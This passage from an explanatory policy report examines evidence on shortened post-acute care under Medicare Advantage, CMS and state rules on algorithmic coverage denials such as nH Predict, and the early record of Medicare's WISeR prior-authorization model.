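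By late 2017, the share of patients going to a rehabilitation or nursing facility had fallen by 2.5 percentage points more in the chosen areas than in the control areas. Among patients who still went, stays shortened by an extra 1.7 days. *The Effects of a Nationwide Medicare Bundled Payment Reform Program*, a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that specializes in randomized trials, reports that the programme had no detectable effect on the quality of care. The estimates make it unlikely that complications rose by more than about 0.2 percentage points, or deaths by more than about 0.1.

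This is the best evidence that some patients can safely use less facility care. But only about one in six of these patients had a fracture, and most of the others had planned operations. The programme also let clinicians choose who could go home, and no insurer set a date for payment to stop.

J-PAL notes that the trial found much smaller effects than earlier studies of voluntary bundled payment, possibly because the hospitals most likely to succeed had volunteered. Comparisons of people who chose different insurance can mislead in the same way.

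Families took over some of the care that was cut. Werner, Coe and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Post-Acute Care Payment Reform*, used the same random assignment to study more than two million joint replacement patients. Because of the programme, the share who needed help with daily activities after home health care ended was 1 to 2 percentage points higher, a relative increase of 9 to 15 percent. Relatives probably provided most of that help. Earlier evaluations estimated savings of $500 to $800 per operation, according to *Medicare Payment Reform Saves Money on Surgeries*, a summary from Penn LDI, the lead researcher's institute. Relatives may lose less than that in wages, but this comparison leaves out the effects on their health.

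In the survey *Preferences for Postacute Care at Home vs Facilities*, patients and caregivers generally preferred recovery at home, but caregivers favoured a nursing facility when caregiving would take more than eight hours a day.

### Conflicting results from the day-21 co-payment

Traditional Medicare's co-payment for nursing facility stays lets researchers study people who leave for financial reasons. It starts on day 21 of a "benefit period", which can include more than one stay. A patient who returns to a facility soon after using 12 days therefore reaches the co-payment after 8 more, while one who has used 5 reaches it after 15. The 2019 study by Werner and colleagues used this difference to estimate the effect of a shorter stay in 291,134 admissions. Each day less in the facility raised the chance of returning to hospital within 30 days of the original discharge by 1.5 percentage points.

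If each day cut from a stay had that effect, a stay five days shorter would raise the risk by 7.5 points. But Kumar's patients whose stays were about five days shorter returned to hospital slightly less often. The estimate applies only to people who left because of the co-payment, who may have been less ready to leave than people a case manager judged well enough to go.

The study may also overstate the danger because of how its sample was chosen. The researchers excluded patients who left after day 40 of the benefit period, which removed nearly two-thirds of the stays that began partway through a benefit period. A patient admitted on day 35 was therefore included only if they left within about five days, and patients who leave that soon have often gone back to hospital. When the researchers left out patients who went straight from the nursing facility to hospital, and counted returns in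 the 30 days after the facility stay, the effect fell to a still substantial 0.9 points per day.

Brian McGarry of the University of Rochester and colleagues at Harvard studied the same co-payment and reached almost the opposite conclusion, according to McKnight's Long-Term Care News, a trade publication. In nearly 1.5 million stays from 2007 to 2015, leaving around day 20 was followed by slightly fewer deaths and no statistically significant rise in falls or returns to hospital. About 30 percent of those who left on day 20 went home without further services. One of the researchers, J. Michael McWilliams, estimated that about 10 percent of nursing facility patients could safely go home a week earlier. But the team followed patients only to day 28, so it would have missed a decline that began two weeks after someone left.

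A third study, *The Value of an Additional Day of Post-acute Care* (Werner, Coe and colleagues, 2023), helps explain how both findings could be partly right. Where more people have Medicare Advantage, nursing facilities tend to shorten stays for everyone, including patients in traditional Medicare. The study used this pattern to estimate the benefit of an extra day. On average, an extra day reduced returns to hospital only slightly. It helped most for patients with the most complex conditions, who had the longest predicted stays, and for people whose stays were shorter for reasons unrelated to their health.

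The last group is the most relevant here because a coverage cut-off based on a forecast could also end a stay for a reason unrelated to the patient's health. The savings from avoided hospital stays were less than the cost of the extra days, which matters to a plan's budget but is not a factor in Medicare's coverage test.

### Healthier members and hidden harm

People who choose Medicare Advantage tend to be healthier than others of the same age and sex, and Werner's 2019 paper suggests that this could explain Kumar's results. Weighting can correct only for traits that appear in the records. But Kumar's team found no difference in deaths between the groups after six months or a year, which is some reassurance that the groups were comparable.

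Huckfeldt, Shier and colleagues (2024), in *Postacute Care for Medicare Advantage Enrollees Who Switched to Traditional Medicare*, deal with this problem better. Until the end of 2015, Ohio's retired public employees had to use a Humana Medicare Advantage plan to get their retiree health benefits. The retirement system then dropped the plan, and about three-quarters of the retirees moved to traditional Medicare. The researchers compared changes in care for all the retirees, including those who stayed in Medicare Advantage, with changes for other Humana members in Ohio and for public retirees in Kentucky, whose mandatory plan continued. This avoids comparing people who chose one kind of insurance with people who chose the other.

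The study covered 4,613 hospital stays for stroke, hip fracture or other leg fractures. After the change, the share of Ohio retirees going to inpatient rehabilitation rose by 9.7 percentage points, from a base of 5 percent. Readmissions and deaths within 30 days did not clearly change, but the sample was so small that the true effect on readmissions could have been anything from a fall of 3.1 points to a rise of 4.9. The researchers did not measure whether patients could walk or dress, although restoring those abilities is the main purpose of rehabilitation. Humana did not hire naviHealth until 2017, so nH Predict played no part.

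Studies of function disagree. Achola, Stevenson and Keohane (2023), in *Postacute Care Services Use and Outcomes Among Traditional Medicare and Medicare Advantage*, asked 2,357 people about their care after hospital, and fewer Medicare Advantage members reported that their functioning had improved. Prusynski, D'Alonzo and colleagues (2024), in *Differences in Home Health Services and Outcomes*, compared 107,102 Medicare Advantage home care patients with 178,195 in traditional Medicare. The Medicare Advantage patients had fewer visits and were less likely to improve in self-care and mobility, but they were more likely to remain in the community. Neither study used a natural experiment like Ohio's, so differences between the people who choose each programme could explain some of these results too.

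*Assessment of Differences in Inpatient Rehabilitation Services* (Cao, Nie and colleagues, 2020) examined more than a million rehabilitation admissions and found no substantial loss of function among Medicare Advantage members. But members' stays after a stroke were only 1.15 percent shorter, or about four hours over a two-week stay. The study also left out patients whose plans had refused them admission.

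Even a perfect comparison of averages could miss serious harm to some patients. Suppose a plan shortens the stays of 1,000 patients. For 900 of them, leaving sooner lowers the chance of returning to hospital by 3 percentage points, which prevents 27 returns. For the other 100, who needed longer, it raises the chance by 12 points, which causes 12 returns. The overall rate falls by 1.5 points, the same improvement that Roy's team found. A limit set at the average stay would put patients like those 100 at the greatest risk.

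The largest studies also leave out many of the frailest patients. Roy's team excluded anyone who had been in hospital or received post-acute care in the previous 100 days, and Kumar's excluded anyone with a hospital or nursing home stay in the previous year. *Medicare-Covered Services Near the End of Life* covers a sicker group, 654,007 people in their last six months of life. Medicare Advantage members who left hospital alive were 5.2 percentage points less likely to go to a rehabilitation or nursing facility and 1.1 percentage points more likely to go home with no care at all. Everyone in the study died, so it cannot show whether more care would have kept some of them alive.

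### Delays and bills

Most of these studies follow patients only from hospital discharge, so they miss harm from waiting in hospital for a plan's approval. Roy and colleagues cite reports from hospital staff that Medicare Advantage plans often delay a patient's move to the next facility. The American Medical Association says in *OIG reports blast prior authorization use in Medicare Advantage* that such delays harm patients. But the inspector general's reports it discusses count denials and appeals, and do not measure how waiting affected patients' health. Delay was not a large problem for Kumar's hip fracture patients, whose hospital stays averaged 5.0 days in Medicare Advantage and 4.9 in traditional Medicare. Those figures predate the rise in denials of nursing care at UnitedHealthcare.

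Families can also prevent medical harm by paying for care themselves. Kumar's and Roy's teams counted the days a patient spent in a facility, regardless of who paid. They would count Gene Lokken as a patient with a long stay, without recording that his coverage was cut off or that his family paid for his care.

Some out-of-pocket cost is normal even with coverage. In traditional Medicare, the co-payment from day 21 was $209.50 a day in 2025, according to MedPAC (2024), which advises Congress on Medicare. A patient without other insurance who used all 80 remaining covered days would owe $16,760. Without coverage, the same 80 days would cost $32,000 to $37,600 at the prices Lokken's family paid. The known bills come from lawsuits and news reports, where large sums are more likely to appear, so they do not show what a typical family pays after a cut-off.

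### Patients whose coverage ended at an nH Predict date

None of these studies measured what happened to patients whose coverage ended on the date nH Predict had forecast. Their data did not include the forecast or the date of any notice, and Roy's team did not have details of patients' plans. naviHealth's results for a plan in the Northeast are more relevant, but they are averages for all of the plan's patients.

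A proper study would need the outcome of every appeal, as well as the forecasts, notice dates and medical records needed to test whether forecasts act as limits. Researchers could link these to the records that nursing facilities and hospitals already send to Medicare, which show when patients left, whether they returned to hospital and whether they died. They would also have to ask families, some months later, how well the patient was functioning, what help they had given and what they had paid.

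Patients who keep coverage would usually be sicker than those who lose it, so comparing the two groups would not be enough to show what shorter stays do. Fast appeals might offer a fairer comparison. If the independent review organisation assigns cases to its physicians more or less at random, and some side with patients more often than others, similar patients keep or lose coverage partly by luck. Researchers could compare patients whose cases went to strict reviewers with those whose cases went to lenient ones. This would cover only people who appeal. If naviHealth took over in different regions at different times, researchers could use those dates to study everyone else.

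Such a study would have to be large. If 20 percent of patients normally returned to hospital, the study would need about 3,000 patients in each group to reliably detect a rise to 23 percent, even if every patient in one group lost coverage and every patient in the other kept it. The 300 patients in the UnitedHealth lawsuit are too few, but UnitedHealth and Medicare's review contractors should have records on many more.

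## What regulators could see, and the rules they have made

Medicare's own figures showed almost no sign that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for post-acute care was more than doubling. CMS required each Medicare Advantage plan to report how many requests it approved and denied in total, but not what the requests were for. Responding to comments on a later data proposal, CMS acknowledged that it had "no data" on denials of particular services.

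A plan's overall denial rate can barely change even when its denial rate for one type of care rises sharply. Suppose 3 in every 100 requests are for post-acute care, and the denial rate for them rises from 9 to 23 percent. The overall rate rises by only 0.42 percentage points (3 percent of 14), which is about how much UnitedHealthcare's rose.

CMS had considered asking for more detail but decided against it. According to the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, CMS reasoned that publishing figures for each service "could be overwhelming because of the volume of information presented". That is a fair concern for people choosing a plan, but CMS could have collected the detailed figures for its own staff and published a summary.

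### What investigators asked CMS to do

The Senate subcommittee's staff made three recommendations in October 2024:

- CMS should collect prior authorization data for each type of service.
- It should audit insurers whose denial rates rise sharply.
- It should require insurers' internal committees on prior authorization to stop predictive tools from unduly influencing reviewers, and require insurers to disclose how they use such tools.

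CMS had already rejected a similar disclosure proposal when it wrote its 2024 rule on prior authorization. Some commenters wanted insurers to report which AI tools they used and who took part in each decision, but CMS said the value did not outweigh the extra effort for insurers. Senate staff replied that without this information, it is hard to see how CMS could verify that insurers use AI only as the rules allow.

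In June 2026, HHS OIG also asked for data on each request, including the type of service and the contractor that decided it. The contractor matters because an insurer may use naviHealth for some members and its own staff for others, and a single rate for the insurer would blend the two. The inspector general asked CMS to find out why denial rates vary so much and to fix whatever problems in the first reviews lead insurers to reverse nearly all nursing denials that are appealed. CMS neither accepted nor rejected any of the five recommendations in the two reports. Its next update on the request for contractor data is due on December 7, 2026.

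CMS has made more progress on collecting data about services. It proposed a new collection in August 2024, and the White House budget office approved it in September 2025, according to the CMS memo to insurers *Service Level Data Collection for Initial Determinations and Appeals* (Mulcahy, 2025). Plans could volunteer for a pilot in 2026, and CMS expected to extend it to all plans in 2027, according to AHE's *CMS announces pilot on MA service level data collection*.

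Under CMS's *Service Level Data Collection for Initial Determinations and Appeals*, plans would report every quarter. For each decision, they would give the service, the diagnosis, and whether it was a "concurrent review", meaning one made while the patient was already receiving care. The concurrent review data could finally give CMS a count of decisions to stop paying for nursing stays, the decisions for which coordinators use nH Predict. The data will not be available for several years, according to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026).

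### The federal rule on medical necessity

The main federal limit on algorithms is a general rule about how Medicare Advantage plans make coverage decisions. CMS issued it in April 2023, and it has applied to coverage since January 1, 2024. A plan must use traditional Medicare's coverage criteria where these are fully established. It may write its own criteria only to fill gaps, and must base them on published evidence and make them public. Each decision must consider the patient's medical history, the physician's recommendations and the clinical notes. Before a plan denies care on medical grounds, a physician or other professional with relevant expertise must review the case.

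CMS explained that in post-acute care, this means a plan may not offer home visits instead of a nursing facility stay if a hospital doctor orders the stay and the patient meets Medicare's test for one. Of the substitutions an insurer could make, this one saves it the most money.

Insurers then asked how this affected their software. Reed Smith's *CMS confirms Medicare Advantage organizations may use AI in making coverage* (2024) reports that CMS confirmed in a memo of February 6, 2024 that plans may use algorithms and AI in coverage decisions. The plan is responsible for making sure that the tool follows the rules, according to JD Supra's *CMS Issues Guidance on Usage of AI*. An algorithm would break those rules if it based its decision on a larger data set instead of the patient's own history, doctor's advice and notes, according to the memo as quoted in AAMC's *CMS Addresses Use of AI by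 Medicare Advantage Plans*.

Under the memo, a plan may also use software to predict how long a patient will stay, but it may not end coverage on the prediction alone. Before it issues a termination notice, it must reassess the patient and find that he or she no longer qualifies.

However, the memo does not stop a manager from judging coordinators by how closely stays match the forecast, or a coordinator from using the forecast to time a review. A medical director who mentions both the forecast and the patient's progress could argue that the forecast was not the only reason for the decision. Senate staff similarly criticized CMS for never explaining how plans should keep a forecast from influencing decisions in individual cases.

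### Who checks

Patients can challenge their own denials, but only CMS can examine how a plan treats all its members. CMS routinely audits plans, and for 2024 it added audits focused on the new coverage rules. It estimated that the two kinds of audit together would cover plans with about 88 percent of Medicare Advantage members. Physicians would review some denied requests, but CMS did not say how many.

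Wrongful denials of post-acute care are hard to spot without reading the file. If one in ten of a plan's denials is for post-acute care, a random sample of 40 denials would include about four. If one of those four were wrong, an auditor could not tell whether it was a single mistake or part of a pattern. Senate staff therefore wanted CMS to send more physicians to plans whose denials of one service had jumped, as UnitedHealthcare's had.

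CMS later dropped a proposed separate audit of insurers' own coverage criteria after the industry complained of duplicate audits, according to a CMS document posted by the American Hospital Association. CMS kept a reduced yearly collection of the criteria and said it might later add them to its ordinary audits.

CMS can fine a plan or stop it from enrolling new members, but it does not appear to have announced a penalty against any plan for letting a length-of-stay forecast decide coverage. The rule also did not quickly fix first reviews. In June 2024, five months after the rule took effect, insurers were still reversing 95 percent of appealed nursing denials, according to the inspector general.

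### The AI safeguards that CMS dropped

In late 2024, CMS proposed a rule for 2026 specifically about AI. It would have required plans that used AI or other automated systems to make sure those systems gave members equitable access to care. In April 2025, after the change of administration, CMS left this requirement out of the final rule and said it would consider whether to regulate AI in future.

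The loss was limited, because the proposal was mainly about discrimination, such as a tool that favours one group of patients over another, and would not have banned staff targets based on a forecast. The 2023 rule and the limits on forecasts also stayed in force. But mandatory checks for unequal treatment could have caught problems that nobody can see in a single file, such as the differences by race that Wu and colleagues found when they had a language model act as an insurer's reviewer.

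### Faster decisions and the first public figures

CMS finalized another rule in early 2024. Since January 2026, it has given Medicare Advantage plans 7 days instead of 14 to answer a standard request and required them to give a specific reason for a denial. The limit for urgent requests is still 72 hours. Plans must also publish their approval rates, denial rates and response times each year, and the first figures, for 2025, were due by March 31, 2026.

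KFF collected the figures from six large insurers that together cover 69 percent of Medicare Advantage members. On average, these insurers denied 12 percent of standard requests, from 5 percent at Elevance to 17 percent at UnitedHealth Group. They reversed 67 percent of the denials that patients or providers appealed. They answered half of all standard requests within about a day, well under the limit, but the figures do not show how long the slowest ones took.

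The 12 percent average isn't directly comparable with the 7.7 percent that plans reported for 2024, because KFF weighted each insurer by its number of members, not its number of requests. Earlier KFF research found that insurers with more requests per member deny a smaller share of them, so weighting by members gives a higher average and may exaggerate any rise since 2024. For example, suppose two insurers have the same number of members. One receives 300 requests and denies 5 percent, and the other receives 100 and denies 15 percent. The average weighted by members is 10 percent, but the insurers denied only 30 of the 400 requests, or 7.5 percent.

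The new figures also have the same gap as the old ones, because insurers publish a single combined rate for all services except drugs. A reader who learns that insurers reverse 67 percent of appealed denials cannot tell that the share for nursing facilities was much higher. Insurers also don't have to publish the number of requests or appeals, so one that reports reversing 0 percent of appealed denials could have rejected a thousand appeals or received none.

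In April 2026, CMS (2026) proposed requiring these counts and the share of denials that stand after an appeal, but not a breakdown by service. A bill in Congress, the Improving Seniors' Timely Access to Care Act, would make plans report how many requests they approved or denied using technology such as AI. That count would depend on how "using technology" is defined. UnitedHealth could report no such denials, since physicians make its denials.

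### The insurers' pledge

In June 2025, large insurers promised the government six reforms of prior authorization. They said they would require approval for fewer services by 2026, including common procedures such as colonoscopies and cataract surgery, and would standardize electronic requests by 2027, according to Undark (2026). They also promised more immediate approvals and confirmed that medical professionals would continue to review requests that were not approved on clinical grounds.

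Patients benefit when they no longer need approval for a scan or an operation. But insurers choose which requirements to drop, and they lose the least by dropping those where they approve nearly every request. Dropping those requirements can make an insurer look stricter, because its denial rate rises. If an insurer denies 80 of 1,000 requests, its denial rate is 8 percent. If it then stops requiring approval for services that made up 200 of those requests, all of which it approved, the same 80 denials are 10 percent of the remaining 800.

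The pledge has no penalty for insurers that fall short. Its promise of human review describes what insurers say they already do, and does not address reviewers' targets or the time they spend on each case.

In 2025, Massachusetts ordered the private insurers it regulates to hand over detailed figures for each type of service. It published an analysis of them, then banned prior authorization for many services within an insurer's network, including some that insurers received many requests for and usually approved, such as physical therapy.

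### State laws on algorithms

Several states have passed laws about who or what may deny care. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act (SB 1120) was one of the first.

| State and start date | What insurers may not do | How others can check |
|---|---|---|
| California, January 2025 | Let software deny, delay or change care on medical grounds, or rely solely on data about a group | State regulators can inspect the tool |
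| Texas, September 2025 | Use an automated system to make a denial "wholly or partly" | The insurance commissioner can audit its use at any time |
| Maryland, October 2025 | Let software deny, delay or change care, or rely solely on data about a group | Insurers report whether they used AI in denials |
| Nebraska, January 2026 | Make an AI algorithm the sole basis for a denial on medical grounds | Insurers must disclose that they use such algorithms |
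| Arizona, July 2026 | Deny care on medical grounds unless a medical director reviews the case individually and uses independent judgement | The state insurance department has its usual powers |

Small differences in wording could affect whether a denial is legal. An insurer can satisfy Nebraska's law if a physician adds any real reason of their own to the algorithm's. Under Texas's law, a denial that rests even partly on an automated system could be illegal, but the state would have to show that the system helped make the decision rather than merely sending the file to a reviewer. Arizona's law addresses Cigna's batch denials most directly because it requires an individual review.

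None of these state laws would have helped Gene Lokken, because the Medicare Act overrides them for Medicare Advantage plans. It also overrode most of the claims in his estate's lawsuit. Another federal law, ERISA, keeps states from regulating the health plans that many large employers fund themselves. The state laws mainly protect people who buy their own insurance or whose employer buys it from an insurer.

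The federal government has also tried to restrict state AI laws in general. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and the federal McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 generally leaves insurance regulation to the states. States may therefore find their AI laws on insurance easier to defend than their other AI laws.

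### WISeR: paying reviewers from the savings

In January 2026, Medicare began a programme called WISeR that comes close to testing the argument about incentives. Technology companies review more than a dozen kinds of procedure for patients in traditional Medicare, including steroid injections for back pain and implanted nerve stimulators. The programme operates in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, with one company in each state, and is due to run until the end of 2031.

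A doctor can ask for approval in advance or treat the patient first and have the company review the bill before Medicare pays. The company may use AI, but one of its clinicians must review every refusal. Medicare pays the company a share of what each refusal saves. CMS's *WISeR Model Participant Guide* sets out the calculation for a request made in advance:

payment per refusal = benchmark × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier

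The benchmark is the average amount Medicare has recently spent when a patient in that area had the procedure. The discount is the share of bills for the procedure that Medicare was already rejecting as medically unnecessary in 2025, so that the company is not paid for savings it did not create. The quality multiplier is 100, 95 or 90 percent, depending on measures such as accuracy and speed.

For a procedure with a $2,000 benchmark and a 5 percent discount, a company with a top quality score would earn $475 ($2,000 × 0.95 × 0.25) for a refusal and nothing for an approval.

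### Do the safeguards cancel the incentive?

CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* says the design discourages wrong refusals. The company loses its payment if it later approves the request or the refusal is reversed on appeal. Doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like and ask to speak to a clinician, all at the company's expense. CMS also audits decisions and can withhold payments or remove a company from the programme.

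The financial part of these safeguards is weak. If each extra review costs the company $50, it loses $50 on a refusal that the doctor successfully contests and earns $475 on one that stands. Refusing would still be profitable on average unless doctors successfully contested more than about 90 percent of refusals.

The quality score does little to reduce the incentive to refuse. A company with the best score would earn $47,500 from 100 paid refusals. With the worst score, it would need only 12 more to exceed that amount. The threat of removal is a stronger deterrent, but it depends on CMS finding the mistakes.

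The law firm DLA Piper (2026) points out that a doctor can appeal only after performing the procedure and having the bill rejected. Few doctors are likely to implant a costly device when they know that Medicare will refuse to pay at first. If the patient goes without, there is no bill to appeal, and the company keeps its money. DLA Piper also notes that when Medicare paid earlier auditors a share of what they recovered, their denials created a large backlog of appeals.

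The contractors keep at most a quarter of the saving, so their incentive is still weaker in one respect than a Medicare Advantage plan's. Doctors who get at least 90 percent of their requests approved can earn an exemption from review.

### The case for the programme

In traditional Medicare, doctors can earn more by providing more services, some of which have little value. CMS's request for applications, the *WISeR Model RFA*, cites an estimate that waste accounts for 25 percent of US health spending. CMS chose services for the model that it considers open to fraud or overuse. The USC Schaeffer Center says prior authorization could save money and spare patients unnecessary treatment, but warns that it could also delay necessary care.

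Medicare already required approval for a few services, and CMS reports in the Federal Register (2025) that this significantly reduced spending on them. But the regional contractors that normally process Medicare's bills are paid for the cost of their reviews, so those results provide little evidence about what happens when reviewers earn more by refusing.

### The first months

A month before the launch, Innovaccer, the company handling Ohio, told CMS that its software was unfinished and that it would automatically approve every request until the software was ready. This comes from about 1,000 pages of records that EFF, a digital-rights group, obtained by suing CMS.

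Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that CMS sent warning letters to four of the six companies between January and March. Genzeon, in New Jersey, had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days, although it was supposed to decide within three. Zyter, in Arizona, had sent no decision letters at all. CMS told Virtix Health, in Washington, that its "denial patterns" raised questions about whether it was following the programme's guidance. Genzeon took responsibility for its backlog, and Zyter said its problems were technical and did not affect clinical reviews.

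In April, the Washington State Hospital Association surveyed 16 hospitals, which reported that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures they used to complete in about two. One Ohio provider wrote of patients "crying in pain" while they waited. These reports are strong evidence of delay but weak evidence about incentives, because a company that earns money only from refusals gains nothing by leaving a request unanswered.

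Two of the companies refused more than 20,000 requests in three months, and Virtix refused more than it approved. In Texas, by contrast, Cohere Health approved about 62 percent of requests at first and 84 percent in total after a physician reviewed the rest, according to Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*. The physicians therefore approved about 22 of every 38 requests that had failed the first check, even though the company gave up a possible payment with each approval.

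All six companies are paid under the same formula, so the formula alone cannot explain why Virtix refused so much more than Cohere. The difference could come from the mix of procedures, the quality of the requests or the companies' own rules. Medicare Advantage insurers, which share a basic incentive, also had very different denial rates.

### Fewer procedures, for unknown reasons

Researchers at Brown University and the University of Minnesota used electronic health records from 2024 to June 2026 to compare the six WISeR states with the rest of the country. In the first six months of WISeR, steroid injections for back pain were 15 percent less common than expected, and the other reviewed services were nearly 20 percent less common, according to Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026). The gap was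 widest in the first three months and then narrowed.

Levin-Scherz (2026) points out in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* that services outside the programme did not change significantly. That makes it more likely that WISeR caused the fall. The records also include patients with other insurance, so the effect on Medicare patients may be larger. If half the injections went to people outside traditional Medicare, and nothing changed for them, a 15 percent fall overall would mean a 30 percent fall among those in the programme.

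The lead author, Hannah Neprash, says the researchers cannot yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. They also don't know how much refusals, delays and doctors who stopped asking each contributed to the fall. Ohio could help separate these causes, because if use also fell there while Innovaccer was approving everything, refusals cannot have been the reason.

WISeR is also an imperfect test of paying reviewers from savings, because it introduced prior authorization, AI and the new payment at once. CMS could isolate the effect of the payment by giving some companies, chosen at random, a flat fee for each review and having independent physicians check samples of decisions from both groups. If the companies paid from savings wrongly refused more requests, the incentive would be the likely cause.

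CMS and the public have nevertheless learned far more about WISeR in its first year than they did about naviHealth in its first several years. CMS received weekly status reports and could question a company's refusals within three months. Because CMS is a public agency, EFF could use freedom of information law to get the contracts and the warning letters. Similar records from private insurers have come out only through leaks, a Senate investigation and court orders.

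The programme's future is uncertain. In May 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal spending for Congress, found that CMS should have submitted WISeR to Congress before starting it. In June, a House committee approved a ban on funding it, but that bill stalled. In July, the Senate voted 46 to 50 against taking up a resolution to repeal the programme. The temporary spending law that keeps it going expires on December 11. CMS has considered adding care that is more urgent in later years, and its planning document from June 2025 lists cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances.
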